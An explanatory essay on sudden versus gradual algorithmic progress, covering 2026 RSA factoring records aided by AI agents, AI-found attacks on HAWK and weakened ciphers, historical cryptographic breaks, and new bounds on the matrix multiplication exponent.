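Grace put the average growth of the record at 5.5 digits a year. By the running-time formula, going from 180 digits to 185.5 takes about 1.9 times as much work. A Moore's law doubling every two years provides a factor of only 1.4 a year, so the rest had to come from better methods, better programs and more spending. The record doesn't show how much each contributed. It also depends on how much people want to break it, which may be why it rose by only 18 digits in the ten years after RSA-768. RSA had ended its challenge, and the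 prizes, in 2007.

The two computations that ended this slow decade both used CADO-NFS, an open-source program. *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, which took about 900 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). The second took about 2,700 core-years, 2,450 for sieving and 250 for the linear system, according to the same team's announcement, reproduced in *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). It ran on tens of thousands of machines and took a few months.

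### The records of 2026

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". A single division is enough to check the claim, but nobody could tell how Lu had found the number. Lu joked about using paper and pencil. Scientific American reported that the factoring seemingly involved no AI, but noted that Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, had made contradictory statements. The magazine also guessed that Lu had tried random primes until one worked, which is practically impossible because there are more than 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

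Lu's technical account, published on 9 September, settles most of this. According to kjfriedo's summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the number field sieve and a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS. The main change was to move the computationally heavy parts, including sieving and linear algebra, from CPUs to GPUs. Devin agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the runs. AI was therefore involved, contrary to early reports, but it did not find a new mathematical attack.

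The computation used about 4,900 GPU-days: 643 for choosing the polynomial, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for linear algebra. The sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were unique. These led to a system of equations with about 656 million rows. Lu estimated the cost at $414,000 at market prices, though the work ran on spare capacity. The main computation took about two weeks.

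If RSA-260 is three times as hard to factor as RSA-250, it would have taken about 8,100 core-years on the processors used for the earlier record. Lu needed 13.4 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of roughly 600 of those cores. kjfriedo reports that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work. This gain is hard to divide between hardware and software, as with the GPU methods for linear programming.

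It is also unclear how much the agents contributed, since nobody has done the same work without them. They may mainly have saved Lu months of programming. Lawrence, in *quadratic sieve*, had less success with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex could program every step of the method, but Lawrence couldn't get it to carry out the full analysis with any autonomy.

Lu's record lasted 16 days. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *RSA-896* (2026) that he factored that number on 19 September with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and he lists both primes. He used idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* puts the computation at about 30 GPU-years, on up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days. That is 2.2 times Lu's total, while the formula predicts 2.6 times, so the two programs were probably about equally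 efficient, unless the GPUs differed a lot.

In November Lu also factored RSA-270. It has 270 digits, like RSA-896, but is one bit shorter, at 895 bits, so Weis's record still stood at the start of December.

The two records set within 16 days don't amount to a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump worth at least ten years of progress. From RSA-768 to RSA-260, the record grew by about 1.7 digits a year. Even at that unusually slow rate, the ten digits that Weis added almost immediately afterward are worth only six years of progress. At Grace's 5.5 digits a year, they are worth less than two. Continuing her trend from RSA-129 would have brought the record to 270 digits around the end of 2019, nearly seven years before it reached that length.

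Longer keys are much harder to factor. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook (2026) puts RSA-260 at a security level of about 74 bits, meaning that factoring it takes about as much work as trying 2^74 possible keys. The usual figure for a 2,048-bit key is 112 bits. By the cost formula, a 2,048-bit key needs about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, and a 1,024-bit key about 30 times as much. Factoring the 1,024-bit key would take some 900 GPU-years, which a large company or a state could afford.

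GPUs have also revived the quadratic sieve. Heinrichs and Januszewski's *cuda-mpqs* describes a version that runs entirely on GPUs and factored RSA-155 in July 2026. The number field sieve had factored the same number in 1999. That 27-year gap exaggerates the number field sieve's lead, because few people had reason to keep using the quadratic sieve on numbers this large.

### Attacks on 1,024-bit keys

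Later in September, researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria, the French computer science institute, showed how to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. They were the first to publicly implement a method first described in 2007.

The owner of an RSA key signs a number m by computing m^d with the secret exponent d, and anyone can check the signature with the public exponent. In the simplest form, textbook RSA, multiplying the signatures on 2 and 3 gives a valid signature on 6. An attacker who has persuaded the owner to sign many small primes can therefore sign any product of those primes. The number the attacker wants to sign is rarely such a product, so the 2007 method uses techniques from the number field sieve to express it in terms of numbers the owner has already signed. With enough signatures, this takes less work than factoring.

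Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) relays a report that the attack reduces the computing resources needed by orders of magnitude. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) calls it practical against 1,024-bit keys, which standards bodies have already deprecated, and says it lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. But Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, considers it not very practical yet, though within reach of a state. Ferreira names privacy services from Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets. Such services can use blind signatures, where the signer doesn't see what it is signing, which makes it easier for an attacker to collect signatures on chosen numbers.

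Google DeepMind followed in November with two results on 1,024-bit keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents worked with cryptographers to reduce the cost of forging signatures and also found a cheaper way to factor keys. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) adds that the forgery gets around older signature protections and that the factoring result applies to factoring keys in bulk. These protections typically put a message into a fixed format before signing, so that an attacker can't simply choose convenient numbers.

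Factoring many keys together can take less computation per key because some of the work is the same for all of them. In the small example above, the value of a − 11b depends on m = 11 but not on N. An attacker who uses the same m for a thousand keys can search for smooth values of this expression once and reuse them for every key. Cryptographers had worked out this method years earlier.

The DeepMind results are closer to new mathematics than the September records are, because they change the attack itself, not just the program that carries it out. They don't threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more.

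### Proofs about running time

In late November a rumour spread that AI had broken RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces it to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Citing several sources, Aaronson said that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. The number of steps would then grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits, and longer keys might offer little protection. Less than two weeks later, the two companies jointly announced weaknesses in some unnamed cryptography.

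BigGo Finance named six mathematics papers from Google Research as a likely source of the rumour. Cogentic, a system of AI agents based on Google's Gemini 4 model, produced the papers without human mathematicians. Two of them concern factoring. Charles Guillemet, technology chief of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, said these two only prove the running time of the number field sieve and don't make factoring faster.

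Guillemet was right about the practical consequences but described the proof a little loosely. The usual cost formula for the number field sieve assumes, without proof, that the numbers it produces are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that Cogentic constructed a different algorithm that doesn't need this assumption and proved that its running time follows the same kind of formula. The new algorithm is a Las Vegas algorithm. Such algorithms make random choices and vary in running time, but never give a wrong answer (Cook, 2026, *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*).

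The constant in the exponent of the proved formula is 105 instead of 1.923, so the proved bound on running time is roughly the 55th power of the number field sieve's estimated running time. The formulas differ only in that constant, so the bound never falls below the estimate. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, cites a calculation that the method becomes competitive at around 60 trillion bits. The comparison must be with the best earlier method with a proven running time, which dates from 1992 and has the same running-time formula as the quadratic sieve. Setting that formula equal to the newly proved one gives about 60 trillion bits.

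Faisal also calls the new algorithm deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices, but the deterministic algorithm is in Cogentic's second factoring paper. 杨 presents that paper as the first to guarantee subexponential time for a deterministic method, but a month earlier Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, had proved that the number of steps can grow more slowly than any fixed power of N. The best bound before that was about N^(1/5). Rousseau adapted a counting technique from proofs that Anthropic and others had posted less than a day before, and checked the result with the proof-checking program Lean. For every whole number k, the algorithm factors an n-bit number within C_k × 2^(n/k) steps. The constants C_k can be enormous, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of the steps needed for a key of any particular length.

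## Sudden breaks in cryptography

A single new idea has sometimes cut the computation needed to attack a cryptographic scheme by a factor of millions, and in one case by a factor of about a trillion trillion. Solvers and chess engines have never improved that much in one step. But cryptographers deliberately build schemes on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, so the first good algorithm for such a problem is bound to look like a huge jump.

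### Measuring a break in bits

A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k basic steps, such as trying one key. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work. Cryptographers call an attack a break if it takes clearly less work than the designers promised, even if that is far more than any computer could do. A break is practical if somebody can carry it out.

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a new attack reduced the security of the smallest version of the signature scheme HAWK from 64 bits to 38. It takes 2^26, or about 67 million, times fewer steps than the old attack. At a billion steps per second, the old attack would take 585 years and the new one less than five minutes.

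This jump is harder to express in years of progress. AI Impacts' method divides a gain by the earlier yearly rate of progress, but the best attack on a scheme has often not improved at all before the break. The earlier rate is then zero, so the result is undefined.

One substitute is the price of an attack, which falls even when methods don't improve, because computers get cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, each bit of security lost is equivalent to two years of hardware progress, and HAWK's loss of 26 bits is equivalent to 52 years. This measure is generous, since a loss of just over five bits passes the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. The table applies it to four breaks.

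| Target | Age at the break | Steps before | Steps after | Bits lost | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 (collisions) | 12 years | 2^64 | 2^39 | 25 | 50 years |
| Discrete logarithms for one "128-bit" curve | About 30 years | 2^128 | 2^59 | 69 | 138 years |
| SIKE (smallest version) | 11 years | 2^128 | About 2^43 | About 85 | About 170 years |
| HAWK-512 | 4 years | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 | 84 years |

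The steps are hash computations for MD5, logic gates for HAWK and processor clock cycles for the second SIKE figure, so differences of a few bits between rows mean little.

### MD5 collisions

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. MD5, which Ron Rivest published in 1992, produces 128-bit fingerprints. People sign a document's fingerprint instead of the document, so an attacker who can make two documents with the same fingerprint (a collision) can get one signed and substitute the other. An attacker can expect to find a collision in any 128-bit hash function after hashing about 2^64 files, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files.

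In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented actual MD5 collisions. They had worked out how a small difference between two messages spreads through the function's steps, and chose messages in which a second difference cancels the first. Finding a collision took about 2^39 hash computations, or roughly an hour on a large server. By 2006 Vlastimil Klíma could find one in under a minute on a notebook computer.

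Specialists had been expecting problems with MD5. Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a weakness in its core component in 1993, and Hans Dobbertin found collisions in that component in 1996 and recommended switching to other functions. The break also affected only one of MD5's properties. Finding a file that matches a given fingerprint still takes about 2^123 steps.

### Discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic

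Some schemes rely on the difficulty of undoing exponentiation. For example, 3^4 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover the exponent 4 from 3, 13 and 17, which becomes very hard when the numbers are large.

Cryptographers also use number systems whose elements are polynomials with coefficients that wrap around at a small prime, called the characteristic. With characteristic 2, every coefficient is 0 or 1, which suits computer hardware but also gives attackers extra algebraic identities. In 1984 Don Coppersmith found an attack for characteristic 2 that was faster than any then known for large primes, and many designers avoided characteristic 2 afterwards. For nearly 30 years, the best attacks on these systems had the same kind of running time as the number field sieve for factoring.

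Like that sieve, those attacks searched for smooth elements, and most of the elements they tried were not smooth. In 2013 Antoine Joux, and separately Faruk Göloğlu, Robert Granger, Gary McGuire and Jens Zumbrägel, found ways to write down smooth elements directly. They used the fact that, over a small field with q elements, x^q − x splits into factors x − a, one for each element a of the field. With q = 3, for instance, x³ − x = x(x − 1)(x − 2). Substituting other expressions for x gives many more such factorizations.

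In June 2012 a Japanese team computed a discrete logarithm in a 923-bit field, using 252 processor cores for 148 days. In May 2013 Joux used a new method to compute one in a 6,168-bit field with less than 550 core-hours, about 1,600 times less computation. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Joux chose a field whose structure suited his method.

Unlike the other problems in the table, this one has a usable earlier trend. The record rose from 127 bits in 1984 to 923 in 2012, an average of 28 bits a year. Joux's first result of 2013, at 1,778 bits in February, represented 30 years of progress on a linear trend, well above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but only nine years on an exponential one, just below the threshold.

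The damage came in stages. After the first attacks, researchers thought that one elliptic curve proposed for 128-bit security was unaffected. In 2014 Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Zumbrägel refined the methods and put its security at 59 bits. Discrete logarithms modulo large primes, which are far more common on the internet, did not become easier to compute.

### SIKE

SIKE was designed to let two parties agree on a secret key even if an attacker had a quantum computer. It grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. Both parties start from the same public elliptic curve, and each takes a secret path to another curve. They exchange these new curves, and each repeats its own path from the other's curve, which brings both to the same result. To make this work, each party also has to publish where its path sends certain points on the starting curve.

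Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed in July 2022 that these extra points can be used to recover the path. Their attack uses a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997 to check a guess about a small part of the path without knowing the rest. Similarly, a lock with 100 two-way switches has 2^100 combinations, but if it clicks whenever a switch is set correctly, each switch can be tested separately and opening the lock takes at most 200 attempts.

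The attack recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core. Less than four weeks earlier, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. There had been a warning here too, in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the same extra points to attack variants of the scheme, though not the version its designers recommended.

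SIKE is a clear case of hardware overhang. Koch and colleagues found that processors from about 2020 were 20 times as fast as those from about 2000. At that ratio, the attack would have taken less than a day on a home computer from the turn of the century. The attack's central theorem was also available by then, more than a decade before anyone proposed the scheme.

### HAWK

HAWK hides its secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a rotated square grid, and the secret key gives the rotation that turns it back. An attacker can use an automorphism, a rotation or reflection that maps the grid onto itself. For example, reflecting a two-dimensional square grid across its diagonal leaves only the points on the diagonal in place, and these form a one-dimensional grid.

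HAWK's designers introduced the scheme in 2022 and submitted it to NIST's search for additional signature schemes in June 2023. A year later, outside researchers found an automorphism that undermined one of HAWK's security assumptions, and the designers changed the assumption to exclude it. The slides of *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) describe a trade-off over these years in which HAWK's proofs became more rigorous but their assumptions became less clean.

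Van Gent and Pulles (2025) gave a more specific warning in *HAWK*. They proved that anyone who knew a suitable automorphism could reduce the problem to one with at most half as many dimensions. The computation needed for lattice attacks grows exponentially with the dimension, so this would halve the number of security bits. But they did not know how to find such an automorphism, and their results made them more confident in the amended assumption.

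Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that human experts had reviewed for two years. According to Anthropic, several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management.

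Anthropic says that the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. This refers to the size of the hardest lattice problem that an attacker has to solve, while the exponent of the total gate count falls by less than half. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP*, the technical paper, puts the total at no more than 2^108 gates for HAWK-512, down from 2^150, and 2^182 for HAWK-1024, down from 2^288. Both computations are still far out of reach, so only the small challenge version has been broken in practice. But HAWK-512 no longer meets NIST's lowest security level, which requires that an attack take about 2^143 gates.

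The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. They explain on the scheme's website, *Hawk*, that doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive. HAWK-1024 would still meet the lowest security level, but its public keys take 2,440 bytes and its signatures 1,221. Falcon, a related scheme that the attack does not affect, needs 897 bytes for a public key and 666 for a signature.

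A month earlier, there had also been a false alarm about HAWK. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would run in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen (2026), in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, programmed the attack and traced its failure at larger sizes to the fourth assumption. Relying on announcements alone would therefore overstate the number of sudden breaks.

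### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies say that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They reported the flaws to the US government and are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

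The two companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also did not say how much computation an attack needed before or after them. Outsiders they did not brief therefore cannot tell how many bits of security the algorithms lost, or whether both companies found the same weakness.

The government agencies have added little technical detail. On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other US offices said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In that advisory, the agency described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum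 Cryptography Advisory*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went slightly further. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and kept the British deadline of 2030 for the most important systems.

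Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. The companies have not confirmed which schemes are involved. Soghoian (2026) understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The discoveries are evidence that AI can find new weaknesses in deployed cryptography, but without the details we can't yet use them to measure the size of jumps.

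### The lattice findings

Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published unrelated results on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, assessed them the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) identifies the main result as a quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind used in NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For a lattice whose components have size n, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. Cryptographers had believed it must grow much faster.

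This is an enormous theoretical improvement with no practical effect so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(16 log n), with logs in base 2. At n = 256, log n is 8, so the new attack takes 2^1,024 steps and the old one only 2^256. The new attack becomes faster only when n is nearly 2,000. The standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components, so they never reach the sizes where such an attack would be faster. CIRG estimates that breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations.

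CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but can't say whether better versions will make the standards easier to break. The events of 2013 give some reason for caution. The best algorithm for fields of small characteristic had the same kind of running time, and researchers needed another year to use the new ideas to attack a curve that had seemed safe. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic still considers them among the strongest available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

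### Schemes that held or wore down slowly

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed in 1998, has withstood more study than almost any other cipher. The best known attack on the full version with 128-bit keys, from 2011, takes about 2^126 steps, so AES has lost about two bits of security in 28 years.

AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. By 2000 they had attacks on seven rounds that were slightly faster than trying every key. There is still no attack on more than seven rounds that is much faster than trying every key. In July 2026 Mythos Preview made the best seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of eight to ten bits, but the attack still requires 2^105 chosen messages.

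Large jumps do occur on weakened ciphers. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best previous attack on a 13-round version took 2^86 steps. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected because its designers included spare rounds. Symmetric ciphers like AES and LEA can include them because an extra round adds little computation and the scrambling doesn't need any neat mathematical structure. Public-key schemes need such structure so that the owner of the secret key can easily undo the calculation.

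SHA-1, a hash function from 1995, is an intermediate case. Its designers expected a collision to take 2^80 steps. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues reduced this to 2^69, and the first team to produce a collision, in 2017, needed about 2^63. SHA-1 therefore lost 11 bits of collision resistance in one step and six more over the next 12 years. RSA has weakened even more gradually, as researchers have factored larger numbers.

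### How many post-quantum candidates fell

Famous breaks are poor evidence of how often breaks happen. NIST's competitions are a better sample because they fix the list of schemes in advance. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel Bernstein found that 33 of the 69 original submissions from 2017, or 48 percent, had turned out to be easier to break than AES-128. Attackers had found flaws in 21 of the 69 during the first round, and in 12 of the remaining 48 afterwards.

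Many of those early failures were hasty designs, so the candidates that reached a third round are more informative. Of the 15 in the original competition, three were later broken for good: SIKE and the signature schemes GeMSS and Rainbow. In the newer competition for signatures, NIST began with 40 schemes and advanced nine to the third round in May 2026. One of the nine, HAWK, was broken within 11 weeks. In total, four of the 24 third-round candidates have been broken, or about one in six, though the newer competition isn't over.

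Only SIKE and Rainbow were broken by attacks practical enough for anyone to run against a full-size version. In 2022, Ward Beullens recovered a Rainbow key in a weekend on a laptop, two years after publishing a smaller improvement in attacks on the scheme. GeMSS and HAWK lost too many bits of security to remain attractive, but not enough to make an attack practical.

Counting from the first publication of the underlying design, HAWK was about four years old, SIKE 11, Rainbow 17 and GeMSS about 24. But age is a poor measure of scrutiny, because few people had a reason to attack these designs before NIST considered them for worldwide use.

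### What the breaks imply for other software

These cases show that experts can fail for years to solve a problem efficiently even though a far better solution exists that runs on ordinary computers. Nothing in SIKE's record before July 2022 suggested a loss of 85 bits. Such cases are evidence against the claim that algorithms always improve gradually, and they are too common among public-key schemes to dismiss as anomalies.

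Sudden breaks in cryptography are a poor guide to progress in software that people already use and improve. Cryptographers pick a problem because no good algorithm for it is known, so all the possible progress is still to come when they adopt it. MILP solvers and chess engines had useful methods from the beginning, and their developers improved them step by step. Partial progress also matters less in cryptography. Cutting an attack from 2^128 to 2^100 steps changes nothing for users, while a slightly better chess engine wins more games.

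The breaks also exploited particular structures, such as SIKE's published points or HAWK's symmetries, and did not carry over to schemes without them. Nobody selected AI training as a problem for its difficulty, and large companies already profit from every small saving. A jump of 80 doublings is therefore much less likely in AI training, although a large shortcut could still exist.

The amount of prior effort to break a scheme probably matters most. In all four cases, specialists had published warning signs between one and 29 years before the break, but few people followed them up. The schemes that held best had attracted the most attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, each of five AI models broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder of two tiers. Better estimates would also require a record of failed attacks,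 and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which systems their models failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

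## Theoretical breakthroughs with slow practical gains

A new algorithm can be far better in theory and still be slower on every problem anyone wants to solve. This has been true of the theoretically fastest methods for multiplying large matrices since the 1980s, and it is also true of the one OpenAI's models found in 2026. By contrast, the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm for analysing signals, sped up real programs immediately.

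Theorists mostly judge an algorithm by how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, ignoring constant factors. Suppose an old method takes 2n³ steps and a new one takes a billion times n^2.25. The new method's step count grows more slowly, but it is lower than the old method's only when n exceeds about 400 billion. If n is the number of rows in a square matrix, storing one matrix of that size would take more than a trillion terabytes.

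### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices is found by multiplying the entries in a row of the first by the matching entries in a column of the second and adding the results. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications, so the total is n³, or eight for 2 × 2 matrices.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that eight multiplications were necessary, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), and found a way to do it with seven. Let the first matrix have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second the rows (e, f) and (g, h). Strassen's method calculates these products:

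- p₁ = a(f − h)
- p₂ = (a + b)h
- p₃ = (c + d)e
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₆ = (b − d)(g + h)
- p₇ = (a − c)(e + f)

Adding and subtracting these products then gives all four entries of the answer. For example, the top right entry should be af + bh, and p₁ + p₂ = (af − ah) + (ah + bh) = af + bh. The other entries are p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂ (top left), p₃ + p₄ (bottom left) and p₁ + p₅ − p₃ − p₇ (bottom right).

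The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. A program can split a matrix with 1,024 rows into four blocks with 512 rows each, calculate seven block products instead of eight, and calculate each of those products the same way. Doubling n therefore requires seven times as many multiplications, so the total grows like n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. At n = 1,000, this is 264 million multiplications instead of a billion, a reduction by a factor of 3.8.

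That saving counts only multiplications. Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions for a 2 × 2 product, while the ordinary method needs four. The extra additions don't affect the exponent, but they matter at practical sizes. If a program applies Strassen's method to matrices with 1,024 rows until the blocks have 16 rows, and then switches to the ordinary method, it performs about 1.1 billion operations instead of 2.1 billion. The saving falls from a factor of 3.8 to 1.9. On a real computer it is usually smaller still, because the extra additions move a lot of data through memory.

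### The long descent to 2.37

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that the operation count for multiplying two n × n matrices can get arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because the product has n² entries. The table shows some proven upper bounds on ω and what each would imply at n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Year | Upper bound on ω | n^ω at n = 1,000 |
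|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1,000 million |
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 264 million |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 13.4 million |
| 2013 | 2.37369 | 13.2 million |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 13.0 million |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 13.0 million |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 5.9 million |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 5.6 million |

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd set the 1990 record for the lowest upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication, and progress over the next 36 years was tiny. Davie and Stothers (2013) called their result a small improvement in *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication*. In *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2024) lowered the bound from 2.37287 to 2.37286, which would save less than one multiplication in ten thousand for 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. All of these results refined one technique, the laser method. The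 August 2026 record also drew on AlphaEvolve, an AI coding agent from Google DeepMind.

Nobody uses Coppersmith and Winograd's method or its successors, because their constant factors are so large. Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of any of them.

### The exponent is 9/4

OpenAI's models then improved the bound without the laser method. On 24 September 2026 the company published a proof that ω is below 2.258, and eight days later it published a proof that ω is at most 9/4. On 24 November it published a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, which means no matrix multiplication algorithm can have a lower exponent.

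The October proof showed that a method with this exponent exists without spelling out its steps. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned it into an explicit algorithm. The main trick concerns polynomials. Suppose a polynomial A has to be multiplied by several others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pass multiplies A by P₁ − zP₂, by P₂ − zP₃ and so on instead, where z is the variable. Multiplying the second result by z and adding it to the first makes the middle terms cancel:

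(AP₁ − zAP₂) + z(AP₂ − zAP₃) = AP₁ − z²AP₃

With c such multiplications, the sum is AP₁ − z^c AP_(c+1). If c is large, these two products have no powers of z in common, so the algorithm can read off AP₁ and then work out the others one by one. This gives c + 1 products from c multiplications, but alone it saves nothing, because each difference has one more coefficient than the original polynomials. However, the sum has a gap between its two products, and Pass fits part of another product into it. This gives c + 2 products from c multiplications, and repeating the trick in many variables turns this small gain into a large one.

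The exponent that Pass's construction can approach is

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The logarithm in the denominator reflects the two extra products, and the one in the numerator reflects the computation that longer polynomials require. With c = 10, the formula gives 2.367, which is lower than every exponent obtained with the laser method. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

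Other researchers re-proved the upper bound within weeks. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) both extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Amanov and colleagues also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients could give an exponent below 9/4. For some rectangular matrices, the same ingredients give the best possible exponent. Multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes only slightly more than n⁴ steps, and any method needs at least n⁴ because the answer has that many entries.

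A barrier for one set of ingredients doesn't rule out other approaches, so the November proof needed new ideas. The proof works by contradiction, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it to compress certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. Compressing them repeatedly would make them smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

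The result surprised many researchers, who had expected ω to be 2. It also adds very little to what was known about small matrices. According to Maier, the new theorem proves that at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are needed, while an older one gave a bound of about 2.5n². The new bound is higher only for matrices with more than 625 rows, and at n = 1,000 it is 2.8 million, compared with 2.5 million for the older bound.

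### No sign of practical use

Pass calls the explicit algorithm "galactic", a term for methods that would help only on extremely large inputs. By Pass's formulas, even getting just below the old exponent of 2.371 requires starting from a basic block whose number of rows is thousands of digits long. The number of atoms in the observable universe, around 10^80, has only 81 digits. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, also gives an explicit method, but the discovery has not yet made any program faster. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026) notes that the theorem counts operations in a theoretical model and does not directly speed up existing GPUs. Maier likewise expects no change to practical computing.

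Matrix multiplication did become much faster on some chips, for an unrelated reason. Modern GPUs handle low-precision numbers far more quickly than the 64-bit numbers that scientists often need. A program can therefore multiply matrices of small remainders several times and reconstruct the precise answer from the results. For example, 38 is the only whole number from 0 to 76 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 5 when divided by 11. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Hoefler, 2026) identifies which of these schemes needs the fewest low-precision multiplications. The schemes perform more operations than the direct calculation, but each operation is so much faster that, on Nvidia's B300 chip, they ran up to 83 times as fast as the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic.

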